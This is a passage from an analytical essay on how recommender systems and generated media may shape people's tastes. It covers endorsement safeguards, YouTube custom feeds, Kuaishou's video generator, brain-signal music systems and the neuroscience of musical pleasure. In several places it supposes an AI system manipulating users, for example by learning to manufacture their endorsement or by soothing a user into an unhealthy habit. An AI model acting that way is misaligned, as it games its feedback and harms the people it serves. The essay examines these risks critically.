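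Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome. They conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right standard. Ines's two years support this, since they differ in how the change happened and what she lost by it, and most of the eight notions take neither into account. Carroll, Foote and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of what is optimal.

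### When the system also shapes the endorsement

Endorsement is supposed to capture what the numbers don't measure. But Ines endorses her taste in both years, and in the clip year the service may have produced her endorsement as well as her taste.

Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommender systems existed. On theories in the tradition of Frankfurt, a person is autonomous when her higher-order preferences approve of her ordinary ones. Colburn recounts an objection from Marilyn Friedman, who imagines a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. These theories imply that she would be more autonomous if she suppressed her reluctance. Friedman thinks it more plausible that the reluctance is her own and that her upbringing implanted the wish to obey, since higher-order preferences can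 be manufactured just as others can.

A media service could influence whether people endorse their tastes without anyone planning it. Suppose the company stopped counting plays and instead asked listeners every month whether they were glad of what they had listened to. A system trained on the answers would learn to do whatever made listeners more likely to say yes, which might include playing songs that flatter people for having short attention spans. Asking again later may not expose the problem because, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues note, someone whose preferences a system has locked in may repeat that she wants to stay as she is.

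One reply is to get consent beforehand. Ines's answer in January has the great advantage that this system hasn't influenced it yet. But it is hard to say how far that consent should bind her later. In another of Carroll, Foote and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. If Callard is right, Ines's consent is also less informed than it looks, because she can't yet appreciate the value of what she is agreeing to. She could still agree to a direction, a method and a review date. A general agreement to "personalization" would cover jazz and clips equally, so it is poor evidence that she wanted either.

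Disclosure is a better test of the December answer. The company would tell Ines how its choices had affected her and see whether she still endorsed the result. This would catch an endorsement that depended on ignorance, but not one like that of the woman in Friedman's example, who might know exactly how her parents had raised her and approve of it. The company also may not know enough to make an honest disclosure if its model found the effective features of the clips by trial and error.

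The service could also let Ines return to the ordinary catalogue whenever she liked, but that wouldn't by itself restore her old taste. If Mill is right that such capacities are easily lost through disuse, her patience for whole songs may not come back. A permanent change isn't bad in itself, since someone who has learned to follow jazz may never lose the ability and has no reason to want to. Being able to go back is probably most useful early, while Ines can still enjoy both kinds of music and is a competent judge in Mill's sense. Keeping some whole songs in her queue throughout the clip year would have extended that period.

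A stricter safeguard would let a person's earlier self veto a new taste. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine that Alice's assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health, after which she eats badly and is truly satisfied. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. But earlier selves can also be wrong. A therapy chatbot that kept to what Charlie wanted at the outset might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he would otherwise have come to question. Ines, who rates free jazz at 2 in January, would also have vetoed a taste for it.

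Asking the earlier self about the kind of change is more useful than asking about the taste that results from it. In January, Ines might dislike jazz but be glad for someone to teach her to appreciate it, and she might enjoy a few clips but dread wanting nothing else. The question should draw on what Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that their model captures such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting a person's reward function evaluate the change from one reward function to another.

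None of these safeguards is enough alone, but together they make endorsement much harder to manufacture. The case for a change is strong if Ines approved of that kind of change beforehand, still approves after learning how it happened, and can still enjoy what she moved away from. The jazz year could have met all three conditions if the service had asked her first, but the clip year could not have met the third because she can no longer enjoy whole songs. Together, the safeguards offer less protection to people whose tastes earlier recommenders have already shaped, since they no longer have uninfluenced tastes to consult.

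### YouTube's Custom Feeds

YouTube now gives people a way to say what they want on a large scale. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, YouTube began letting signed-in viewers in the United States describe the videos they want in their own words. YouTube saves each description as a separate feed on the Home page. Its help page for an earlier, experimental version gives the example "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes."

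These feeds select existing videos, but a typed request could direct a generator just as easily. A request is also better evidence of an endorsed preference than a play, because Ines has to think about what she wants before she sees any thumbnails. She could ask for videos that would teach her to hear free jazz, which her viewing history would never suggest. But she may not write the request herself, because the feature's AI also suggests prompts, such as "cozy pop girl feed" (Yildirim, 2026, *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*). If a viewer accepts one, YouTube's records will show a stated wish that its own system wrote, probably from her past behaviour. Even a prompt she types herself may express a taste that years of the ordinary feed helped to form.

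The feeds are also less separate from ordinary recommendations than they appear. YouTube's help page for the experimental version says that videos watched in a custom feed join the viewer's normal watch history and may influence her Home recommendations. That could undercut what Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, thinks may be the biggest benefit, which is keeping a passing curiosity from muddying the main feed. Rijo reports that in the released version, custom feeds disappear if a viewer pauses or turns off her watch history. A viewer therefore can't direct YouTube by her stated wishes alone.

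The feature's success also would not show that viewers endorse what they watch. YouTube says it is monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue. Watch time could rise because Ines gets the jazz lessons she wanted, or because she has found a faster way to reach the clips. To tell these apart, YouTube could give the feature to a random group of viewers, have them write a request before showing them any suggestions, and ask months later whether they still stood by it and whether the feed had helped. It could ask viewers without the feature the same questions. This would show whether people get what they ask for, but not where their wishes came from.

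A prompt expires after 30 days without use, which favours habit over reflection. If Ines asks for free jazz and then spends a month watching clips instead, her request will lapse, but the clips will remain in her watch history.

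## How closely media can be fitted to one person's feelings

A media service can serve or steer Ines's taste only if it can work out what moves her and supply it. With generated media, that would take a closed loop, in which the system measures her response and uses it to adjust what it generates next. Several systems now have parts of such a loop, including one that Kuaishou uses commercially. But few experiments have measured how much more people gain from media fitted to them individually than from media that most people like.

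### Kuaishou's video generator

The generator at Kuaishou comes closest to everyday use, because it already supplies advertisements on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. Cheng and colleagues describe a process with five main steps:

1. A model describes each existing video twice, once for its content and once for its style, rhythm and atmosphere. It then converts each description, together with the footage, into a short series of code numbers.
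2. A recommender takes a viewer's age, gender, region, device and past behaviour, and predicts the codes of videos that would interest her next. This takes about a tenth of a second.
3. A language model turns the predicted codes into instructions for each shot, including its composition, camera movement and pacing. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product.
4. Three software agents plan the pictures, add speech and music, and finish the video with subtitles and effects. They can go back over their work up to twice. This step takes about three minutes.
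5. The system learns from clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Because these are rare and slow to arrive, it also learns from the engagement that other models predict.

In simplified form, the training maximizes

*reward = feedback − λ<sub>1</sub> × shortfall in match − λ<sub>2</sub> × shortfall in quality*

No part of the reward measures emotion. The reward depends partly on how well a video matches the viewer's predicted interests, but a weak match lowers it only if the video falls below a set standard. Once a video meets that standard, a closer match earns nothing more unless it also raises the feedback score. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> adjust during training.

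The codes are detailed enough for very individual videos. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, each description became four numbers with 8,192 possible values each, which allows about 4.5 quadrillion combinations for content alone. The system is limited by the three minutes it takes to make a video. A production line making one video at a time would finish 480 a day, so giving each of 400 million users one new video a day would take more than 800,000 such lines.

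Kuaishou therefore stores the videos and reuses them. Suppose the system predicts that Ines would respond to a guitar advertisement in the style of a quiet home video. If Kuaishou already has a video with those codes, she sees it at once. If it has only a loud guitar advertisement, she sees that one, and the quiet version joins a queue that puts more common styles first. If it has nothing about guitars, she sees the nearest match while the system schedules a guitar video for later.

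Ines therefore never sees a video during the visit that prompted the system to make it, although she may see it on her next visit, as may anyone else with the same predicted codes. People with common interests get a good match quickly, while those with unusual interests, whom the optimist most hopes to help, are the most likely to get a substitute. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care, household essentials and good value, a description that fits a market segment better than a person.

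### How much of the revenue came from generation

The rise of up to 1.87% in advertising revenue came from two changes. Cheng and colleagues first improved the codes while still choosing among existing videos, then added the generator.

| System | Revenue compared with Kuaishou's older ranking system | Revenue compared with its recommender that predicts codes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender that predicts codes | +3.53% | – |
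| The same recommender with better codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

Better codes account for nearly half of the 1.87%. Generation and its accompanying training added about 1%. On a platform this large, that could be worth a lot of money, but it is small compared with the 3.53% Kuaishou had already gained by changing how it selected videos.

Even the 1% may not come from a closer fit, because the generated advertisements could have been better for any viewer, with clearer openings or stronger appeals to buy. Kuaishou could have tested this by showing some viewers videos that the system had generated for people with different interests. If those videos had earned just as much, personalization would have contributed nothing.

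The other evaluations don't settle this. Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, compared the videos with those from a simpler generator. They preferred the full system's videos 52.9% of the time and the simpler generator's 34.4%. This suggests better production, but the videos weren't made for the people judging them. An "interest alignment" score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when the training rewarded alignment. Three AI models produced that score by checking whether each video followed its instructions, so it can't show whether the instructions suited the viewer.

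### Music that follows the listener's brain

Kuaishou infers what people want from what they do, but musicians and engineers have tried for decades to use brain activity directly. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes a public performance in 1965 in which the composer Alvin Lucier used brain waves to control percussion instruments. Ehrlich and colleagues built a system that generated music continuously and changed it in response to the listener's brain activity.

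The generator had two controls, each running from 0 to 1. Valence set how positive the music should sound, and arousal set how energetic. Simple rules linked them to features of the music. For example, the length in seconds of the shortest note was

*0.3 − 0.15 × arousal*

so the most energetic music moved twice as fast as the calmest. Higher arousal also added notes and made some of them louder. Valence affected the pitch and chose among seven scales, from the darkest to the brightest.

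Eleven people rated 13 musical excerpts. The typical listener's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the system's arousal setting, but only 0.52 with its valence setting. The system could make music feel energetic more reliably than happy, even though its rules were based on psychological research.

Ehrlich and colleagues then tested a closed loop, in which the music changed in response to the listener's brain activity. Five people wore a headset that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers used a three-minute session of happy and sad music to train a classifier to tell the two responses apart. The classifier then set the music's controls about twice a second while participants tried to make the music happier or sadder, mostly by recalling or imagining emotional events. Three of the five succeeded in at least one direction, by a lenient statistical standard.

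In this loop, the listener learned to control the music. A commercial service would want the opposite, a system that finds music the listener will enjoy, and this system did not do that. If Ines had come home sad, it would have played her sad music.

There is still little research of this kind. In *Music in the loop*, Sayal, Direito and colleagues (2025) found only 15 studies that used music in neurofeedback, which trains people to control their own brain activity. The studies had no agreed measure of success. In one, pianists adjusted live performances to the activity of a listener's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. In another, the volume of classical music changed with the listeners' brain waves without their knowing it. A service could use a similar feedback loop, since it needs no effort or intention from the listener.

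### Choosing songs to give people chills

The Chill Brain-Music Interface, described in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025), was closer in aim to a music service. It was designed to choose songs that would give a particular listener chills, the shivers or goosebumps that can accompany intense pleasure in music. All of the researchers work for VIE, which makes the sensor they used.

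Twenty-four people each supplied three songs that had given them chills. They listened to 90 seconds of each, along with three songs from another participant, while earphones with electrodes recorded their brain activity. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. On average, they had 20.7 chills and rated their pleasure at 86.1 for their own songs, compared with 6.7 and 57.1 for the other person's.

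The researchers used these recordings to build two models for each listener. The first predicted pleasure from a song's sound. The second predicted from brain activity whether the listener was hearing one of her own songs or one of the stranger's, which was a proxy for high or low pleasure. It was right 73.6% of the time on data the researchers had held back.

That figure probably overstates how well the second model performs. The researchers cut each recording into four-second windows that overlapped by half, then divided the windows at random between training and testing, so many test windows shared some of their signal with training windows. The model may also have learned to recognize familiarity, since people knew their own songs and may not have known the stranger's.

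The first model then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts for each listener. The researchers made two playlists from the top of the ranking and two from the bottom. For one playlist in each pair, they updated the ranking after every song, using the listener's pleasure as estimated from her brain activity. The other playlist kept the original ranking. All four playlists began with a song from the middle of the ranking, and this song is excluded from the count of chills. Twenty listeners provided usable results.

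| Playlist | Average chills over six songs | Average pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking, updated from brain signals | 10.50 | 69.47 |
| Top of the ranking, sound of the songs only | 9.50 | 60.05 |
| Bottom of the ranking, sound of the songs only | 6.25 | 51.06 |
| Bottom of the ranking, updated from brain signals | 4.90 | 49.17 |

The averages fall in the order the researchers hoped for. The playlist at the top of the table produced significantly more chills than the one at the bottom, and significantly more pleasure than either playlist designed to please less. But brain signals gave no significant advantage over the sound of the songs alone, for chills (*p* = 0.242) or for pleasure (*p* = 0.443). The playlist based on sound alone did not significantly outperform either low-ranked playlist on either measure.

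Brain signals may still be useful despite this result. The gap in pleasure was 9.4 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 22. If 9.4 is the true gap and listeners vary as much as these did, a single comparison would need about 70 listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Kondoh and colleagues put more weight on their finding that pleasure, as estimated from brain activity, was higher during the high-ranked playlist with updates than during the one without. But the same model produced that estimate and guided the updates. The ratings and chills are better evidence, because a system that picks songs to raise a score will tend to raise it whether or not the listener enjoys the music more.

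It is also unclear how much the playlists' appeal depended on individual taste, since most participants may have enjoyed the same top-ranked songs. The study could have measured what individual ranking added by also playing each person a playlist ranked for somebody else. The clearest personal effect came from people's own favourite songs, which they heard before any ranking. They rated these about 17 points higher than the best playlist, although the comparison is inexact because they rated the songs one at a time and the playlist as a whole.

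### Editing a picture for one viewer

EROS, a system from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, changes images to make a viewer feel better or worse. In *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, Lin and Zhang (2026) give the example of warming the light in a photograph for a homesick friend. The system keeps as much of the original picture as it can and has only two emotional targets, positive and negative.

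The system first predicts whether a picture is positive or negative and finds the part most responsible for that prediction. It then uses a large collection of rules that the researchers derived from about 120,000 images labelled by emotion. Each rule specifies a replacement with a subject, a quality, an action and a setting. The replacement for a fire might be flowers or a rainbow if the goal is a more cheerful picture. An image generator repaints the chosen area, and the system enlarges the area if its predictor has low confidence that the new picture conveys the intended emotion.

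The system personalizes its edits by storing the viewer's responses. When a viewer accepts an edit, the system saves the idea with a description of the original picture and can reuse it on similar pictures. When she rejects one, the system becomes less likely to use its parts again, and it drops a subject after more than three rejections in a row. If Ines found skulls exciting and her sister found them disturbing, the system could learn to edit pictures differently for each sister without retraining the model.

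Lin and Zhang ran six experiments with 296 participants and 33,380 trials. In one, people compared single edits by EROS with the output of 11 other methods, including colour changes, general image editors and OpenAI language models combined with the same image generator. They preferred EROS to most alternatives. It did about as well as the OpenAI combination at making pictures positive and much better at making them negative, perhaps because the OpenAI models' safety rules discourage disturbing images.

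In the interactive experiment, 35 people judged successive edits until one produced the target emotion or they had seen five. EROS succeeded on the first attempt 74.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the OpenAI combination. EROS's success rate rose to 89.5% within two attempts and 98.7% within five.

Extra attempts would raise the total even if the system learned nothing, so the rise may not reflect learning. If every attempt had an independent 74.9% chance of success, 93.7% of pictures would succeed within two attempts. In fact, second attempts succeeded about 58% of the time, presumably because the remaining pictures were harder.

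The researchers also tested a version of EROS that ignores the memory, but in a separate online experiment with different people and a different procedure. In the comparison with the OpenAI combination, this version succeeded 77.8% of the time on the first attempt, 90.2% within two and 97.3% within five. These rates are close to those of the full system, so they give no sign of a large benefit from personalization. Because the experiments differed, they can't rule out a benefit.

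Lin and Zhang offer more direct evidence that viewers have stable preferences. They showed people two edits of a picture, each based on a different idea, and later showed the same two ideas applied to a similar picture. People chose the same idea 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One participant repeatedly chose floating trash to make a scene negative, while another repeatedly chose an arsonist.

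Consistency alone doesn't show that people's tastes differ. If everyone had the same tastes and a 79% chance of picking the stronger of the two ideas each time, they would repeat their own earlier choice about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), which is almost exactly the rate the experiment found. To find out whether tastes differ, the researchers could test whether each viewer's earlier choices predict their later ones better than other people's choices do.

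Selected photographs produced the target emotion more often than generated edits did. As a benchmark, the researchers picked photographs at random, with no personalization, from those that people had labelled with the target emotion. These succeeded on the first attempt 84.7% of the time, against 75.4% for the edits. The task for EROS was harder because it had to preserve the original picture. That constraint matters to someone who wants a happier version of her own holiday photograph, but a service meant only to cheer Ines up could use any picture.

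### Predicting the average person and predicting Ines

Models already predict the average viewer's feelings fairly well. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 models that can interpret images. When estimating how strongly people would feel various emotions, the best ones had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 with human ratings across three sets of images. They did worse on arousal, with correlations of about 0.5, and tended to overestimate how strongly people would react.

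The researchers also gave two of the models each rater's age, gender, country and emotional state at the start of the session, but this had only small and inconsistent effects on the accuracy of the predictions. A record of each rater's past reactions might have helped more. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a service could fit media to people's feelings using a demographic profile.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of knowledge matters so much. Suppose Ines's enjoyment of the songs in a catalogue follows a bell curve, and the service plays the one that it expects her to enjoy most. Her expected enjoyment, in standard deviations above an average song, is

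*r × m(n)*

where *r* is the correlation between the service's predictions and her actual enjoyment, *n* is the number of songs and *m(n)* is how far the best of *n* songs typically stands above the average. For 10,000 songs, *m* is about 3.85. For a million, it is 4.86.

| Accuracy of prediction (*r*) | 10,000 songs | 1,000,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Multiplying the catalogue by a hundred raises Ines's enjoyment by 0.3 at the lower accuracy. Raising the accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 with the smaller catalogue raises her enjoyment by nearly 0.8. A generator that only adds more songs of the same general kind will help much less than a better understanding of Ines would.

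A generator could do better than this arithmetic suggests by making songs that the catalogue lacks, such as the hurdy-gurdy ballad. It could also learn faster than a recommender, because it can change one feature at a time. Two recordings in a catalogue differ in melody, singer, tempo and much else, so when Ines prefers one of them, it's hard to infer why. If the generator plays her the same song at two tempos, it can attribute her preference to the tempo. None of the experiments above tested whether changing one feature at a time makes predictions more accurate.

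### Channels for one viewer

Commercial products mostly generate media without measuring how the viewer feels. OpenAI's Sora feed is gone, but other companies still offer generated video. 凤凰网's *谷歌正在打造一台“AI红果机”，把你的生活拍成24小时播放的爆款剧* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes three examples. Showrunner, from the Amazon-backed company Fable, makes an animated episode from a user's prompt. One website streams an endless show while viewers type suggestions and vote on the plot. Fairground AI Creator TV, a free, ad-supported channel that opened in July 2026, broadcasts only generated programmes, 24 hours a day.

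None of these systems works like the closed loop that Ines's music service might build. Showrunner responds to requests, as Spotify's planned remix service would. The website responds to a crowd, and Fairground shows everyone the same schedule.

Google has proposed going further in a patent application titled "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User", which covers a private television channel called My Channel. The system would use a viewer's demographic details, viewing history and favourite genres to generate programmes, and could add current events to its prompts. It could also use the viewer's photographs, videos and voice to make her the main character. In one of Google's examples, a viewer named John can choose among a crime comedy, a romance, a science-fiction adventure and an action thriller, all starring him. In another, someone who has watched highlights of a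 cricket star appears with that player at the World Cup. Another component would insert personalized advertisements.

According to 凤凰网, there is no evidence that Google is developing the complete product, though it already has many of the parts. Its filmmaking tool Flow lets people create a digital double with their own face and voice, and YouTube has their viewing histories. As the article describes it, the channel would learn from what people watch, so it would have the same trouble as a recommender in telling whether John enjoyed a film or just left it on.

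John's thrillers do have one clear advantage over a catalogue, since no studio has made a film about him. Generating one that is about him takes only his face, his voice and some facts about his life, not a subtle understanding of his taste. Similarly, a song that mentions Ines's street or her late father might move her more than a better song about strangers. This could be the first way generated media outdo selection from a catalogue, although the novelty might wear off quickly.

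### Testing generation against selection

A fair test would give a recommender and a generator the same information about each listener and the same number of her reactions to learn from. The recommender should choose from a full catalogue, since beating a small or badly chosen one would prove little. Each listener would then rate songs from both systems, including some that each had picked or made for her and some that each had picked or made for another participant.

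| | For this listener | For another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the catalogue | 70 | 60 |
| Generated | 74 | 68 |

In this example generation wins by 4 points because the generator's songs are more widely liked, not because they fit each person more closely. Its songs gain only 6 points when they reach the right person, while the recommender's gain 10. A company that ran only the usual comparison, 74 against 70, could easily advertise this result as a success for personalization.

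The test should also track the fit over time. If the generator learns from Ines, the gap between songs made for her and songs made for others should be wider at the fiftieth song than at the first. If the gap stays the same, the system may have placed her in a broad category at the start and learned little about her since.

Listeners may also react to the idea that a machine made a song, apart from how it sounds. Ines might think less of a love song if she believes that nobody felt what it expresses, or she might enjoy it more because it is hers alone. The researchers could tell only half of the listeners where each song came from. Ratings from the uninformed half would measure how well the sound itself suits people, while ratings from the informed half would better predict how people would respond to a real service, since subscribers know where their songs come from. If knowing the origin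 lowered enjoyment, a company would have a reason to keep it vague, and its listeners' pleasure would then depend partly on a false belief.

Familiarity makes the comparison harder, because Kondoh and colleagues' participants brought songs they had listened to for years. A new song can't have that familiarity on first hearing, whoever made it. A generated song might affect a listener more strongly than every unfamiliar recording in the catalogue, but less strongly than the song that played at her father's funeral. Researchers should therefore compare the generator with recordings that the listener doesn't know, and report her favourites separately.

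## Whether a strong emotional response shows what a person wants

Even if the generator passes the test, and Ines gets chills from its songs more often than from any unfamiliar recording in the catalogue, the songs might not be what she wants. That depends on how a strong response relates to enjoyment, to the urge for more, and to what she later values. Researchers have studied these links most closely in music, where they can time a response almost to the second.

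### Dopamine and chills

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that the brain releases in response to rewards such as food, money and drugs. In an experiment published in 2011, researchers in Montreal tested whether music also triggers its release. They started with 217 volunteers who said that music gave them chills, and five rounds of screening left eight. Each person supplied instrumental pieces that reliably gave them chills at the same point each time. For comparison, they also listened to pieces that other participants loved but they found neutral.

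The researchers first injected a mildly radioactive substance that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it occupies some of those receptors and leaves fewer for the substance. During the music that caused chills, binding fell by about 6% to 9% in parts of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. This method can't show when the dopamine was released, so the researchers repeated the session with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the caudate, an upper part of the striatum, rose most in the 15 seconds before a chill, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part, peaked during the chill.

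Much of the response therefore comes before the peak, and listeners rated those seconds of anticipation as more pleasant than the whole excerpt. A system that rewarded any strong response could learn to produce anticipation without the peak, like the service that cut Ines's clips just before the tune resolved.

The researchers studied only eight people, chosen because their chills accompanied intense pleasure. In this group, more intense chills went with greater pleasure (a correlation of 0.71). But the researchers caution that chills aren't pleasurable in themselves, since intense fear can also cause them.

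### What listeners would pay to hear again

In 2013 the Montreal researchers published a study of songs that were new to the listeners. Nineteen participants each heard 60 thirty-second excerpts in a scanner. The researchers had chosen the excerpts to suit each person's taste, with the help of recommendation software. After each excerpt, participants could bid up to $2 of their own money to buy the song.

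Eleven participants made enough bids at every price for a detailed analysis. Activity in their nucleus accumbens accounted for 33% of the variation in bids, and activity in the caudate accounted for another 10%. The auditory cortex, which processes sound, was about as active for unwanted songs as for wanted ones, but its activity was more closely coordinated with that of the accumbens when participants wanted the song. The researchers suggest that the auditory cortex stores patterns from a lifetime of listening, and that a new song becomes rewarding when it meets or exceeds the expectations those patterns create.

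A bid is better evidence than a rating because it costs the listener money. But it shows only that she wants to hear the song again, not why. She might bid $2 because she loves the song or because she can't get the chorus out of her head. Even brain scans, which no music service could use, left more than half of the variation in bids unexplained.

Both studies found correlations, so they couldn't show that dopamine causes musical pleasure. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues tested this with drugs in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019). Twenty-seven people listened to music in three sessions, one on levodopa (which the body converts into dopamine), one on risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and one on a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was given in each session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased people's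 pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both.

This is the best evidence that dopamine contributes to musical pleasure. It also shows that a response can change while the song and the listener's taste stay the same. If Ines responded more strongly on a Friday because she had slept well, a closed-loop system might attribute the stronger response to the song.

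### Prediction error in four chords

Many researchers believe that music gives pleasure partly by playing with expectations. Suppose Ines hears the chords C, F and G. In Western pop, G often leads back to C, so she expects C. If she hears A minor instead, the difference between what she expected and what she heard is called a prediction error.

Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, explain how to measure this with a model that learns the probabilities of chords from a large collection of songs. The surprise of a chord with probability *p* is

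*surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> p*

so a rarer chord is more surprising. Uncertainty is the average surprise of all the chords that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

*uncertainty = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p*

Uncertainty describes the moment before the chord arrives, and surprise the moment after. In an example with invented probabilities, Ines expects C with a probability of 80% in the clear passage, and A minor and F with 10% each. In the unclear passage, she expects C with 40% and six other chords, including A minor, with 10% each.

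| Passage | Uncertainty | Surprise if C comes | Surprise if A minor comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.92 | 0.32 | 3.32 |
| Unclear | 2.52 | 1.32 | 3.32 |

The A minor chord is equally surprising in both passages, but people would probably enjoy it more in the clear one. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, trained a model on 80,000 chords from US pop hits. Then 39 people used a slider to rate how pleasant they found each chord in 30 sequences from those songs, with the lyrics and melodies removed so that nobody would recognize them. People gave high ratings to surprising chords when they had been confident about what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure.

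*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with whole melodies. In a scanner, 24 people used a joystick to rate 50 mostly unfamiliar melodies of about 30 seconds each. They preferred moderate surprises in predictable melodies and few surprises in unpredictable ones. Surprise and uncertainty, together with differences between listeners, accounted for about half the variation in liking.

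The brain results are less consistent. In the 2019 study by Cheung and colleagues, activity in the nucleus accumbens varied with uncertainty alone, not with the combination that predicted pleasure. Stefan Koelsch, one of the researchers, concluded that the region "might not be driving the experience of pleasure per se", according to the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song* (2019). Gold and colleagues argue that the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, does reflect the pleasure of surprise. But the effects were not statistically significant in the area they had chosen in advance, and the expected pattern appeared only in a nearby cluster at a lenient threshold.

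These disagreements matter for anyone who wants to use brain activity as a target. Activity in the accumbens seemed to track what people would pay for in one experiment and how unsure they were about the next chord in another. A service that trained a generator to raise this activity might produce songs that Ines loves, or songs that leave her unsure what comes next.

### Why the target moves

A chord can surprise a listener only if she has learned to expect a different one, such as C instead of A minor. In the 2023 study by Cheung and colleagues, 13 musicians and 12 non-musicians rated how surprising the chords were in the same pop sequences. The model's measure of surprise, based on what a listener would learn from many pop songs, predicted the musicians' ratings better than the non-musicians'. Expectations learned over the long term also explained more than twice as much of people's surprise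 as the sound of the preceding chords did. Adults can even learn what to expect in an unfamiliar musical scale, as the next section describes.

Each song the generator plays also changes what Ines expects. Suppose her expectations in the clear passage come from ten past cases, eight that ended on C, one on A minor and one on F. The service detects that she enjoys the A minor ending and uses it in the next ten songs. She has now heard A minor in 11 of 20 cases, so its surprise has fallen from 3.32 to 0.86. The surprise of C has risen from 0.32 to 1.32, so the ordinary ending is now more surprising than A minor.

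A real listener tracks much more than one chord, and favourite songs can give pleasure for years. But a generator that copied whatever worked last month could be aiming at expectations it had already changed. It would have to keep estimating what Ines has learned to expect as well as what she likes, and some of her apparently stable preference for A minor would turn out to be a preference for something different from what she was used to.

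A listener's response to a song also depends on the music around it. Fritz, Belfi and colleagues (2024), in *The musical brain, volume II*, summarize online experiments by Albury and colleagues in which people judged two sets of melodies, either separately or mixed together. The same melodies seemed more or less likeable and predictable depending on which other melodies people heard with them. A service that controls the whole queue could therefore make a song more appealing by choosing what to play before it.

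Gold and colleagues suggest that musical pleasure is partly a reward for learning. They point out that people and animals will give up money or food for information they can't use, such as the answers to trivia questions. A surprise in a clear passage shows a listener that she has more to learn, and a correct guess in an unclear one shows her that she is learning. If this is right, a system that maximized pleasure would have some reason to keep teaching Ines new patterns, which counters the worry about stagnation. But small novelties would be enough, because a variation on a familiar chorus might reward her as much as starting to learn free jazz, with much less effort.

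Surprise alone doesn't make music rewarding. In *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* (Shany, Singer and colleagues, 2019), 40 volunteers listened to piano pieces by Glass, Mussorgsky and Ligeti in which trained musicians had marked the surprising moments. Those moments produced a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens among people who found the music more pleasant. Researchers therefore distinguish an error in predicting the next sound from a reward prediction error, which is the difference between expected and actual reward. A wrong note at a piano recital, for example, is surprising but worse than what the audience expected.

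### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of having something, from *wanting*, the pull towards it, which a cue such as a smell or a notification can trigger. In his experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues, which suggests that they still liked it without wanting it. Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of addiction describes the reverse, in which drugs make the wanting system more sensitive and craving outgrows enjoyment.

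If media worked the same way, Ines could feel a growing urge to watch the next clip while enjoying each one less. A closed loop that measured how eagerly she continued would record this as success.

The evidence for media is much weaker. The Montreal researchers suggested that the caudate's activity before a chill might correspond to wanting and the accumbens's activity during it to liking. This interpretation is based on when and where the activity occurred, which doesn't show that wanting and liking can change independently.

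Ferreri and colleagues' results make wanting and liking harder to separate in music. If dopamine affected only wanting, levodopa should have made people more eager to hear the songs without making the songs more pleasant, but it did both. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, notes that this challenges the animal studies, which mainly link the pleasure of food to the brain's opioids. Antoni Rodríguez Fornells, one of the researchers, said in a University of Barcelona statement that enjoying a piece, wanting to hear it again and being willing to pay for it all depend on dopamine.

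Music may differ from food because anticipation is such a large part of the experience. Ines starts to enjoy a chorus during the bars that lead up to it, so a drug that heightened anticipation would also make the song more pleasant. If so, wanting and liking may be hard to separate within one song, but they could still diverge over weeks of listening, as the urge to open the app grows without any increase in the pleasure of using it.

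In trials by Hale and Summerfield, people's desire to continue with a chatbot diverged from their enjoyment of it. This is evidence that wanting and liking can separate for a generated product, and it is the closest evidence there is for generated music and video. But a chatbot that acts like a friend differs in many ways from a playlist, so the separation is plausible for music and video but not established.

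### Two selves and one queue

Economists describe the problem differently, without making any claim about the brain. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, introduced earlier, a person's reflective self can decide to stop only if her impulsive self hasn't already moved on to the next item.

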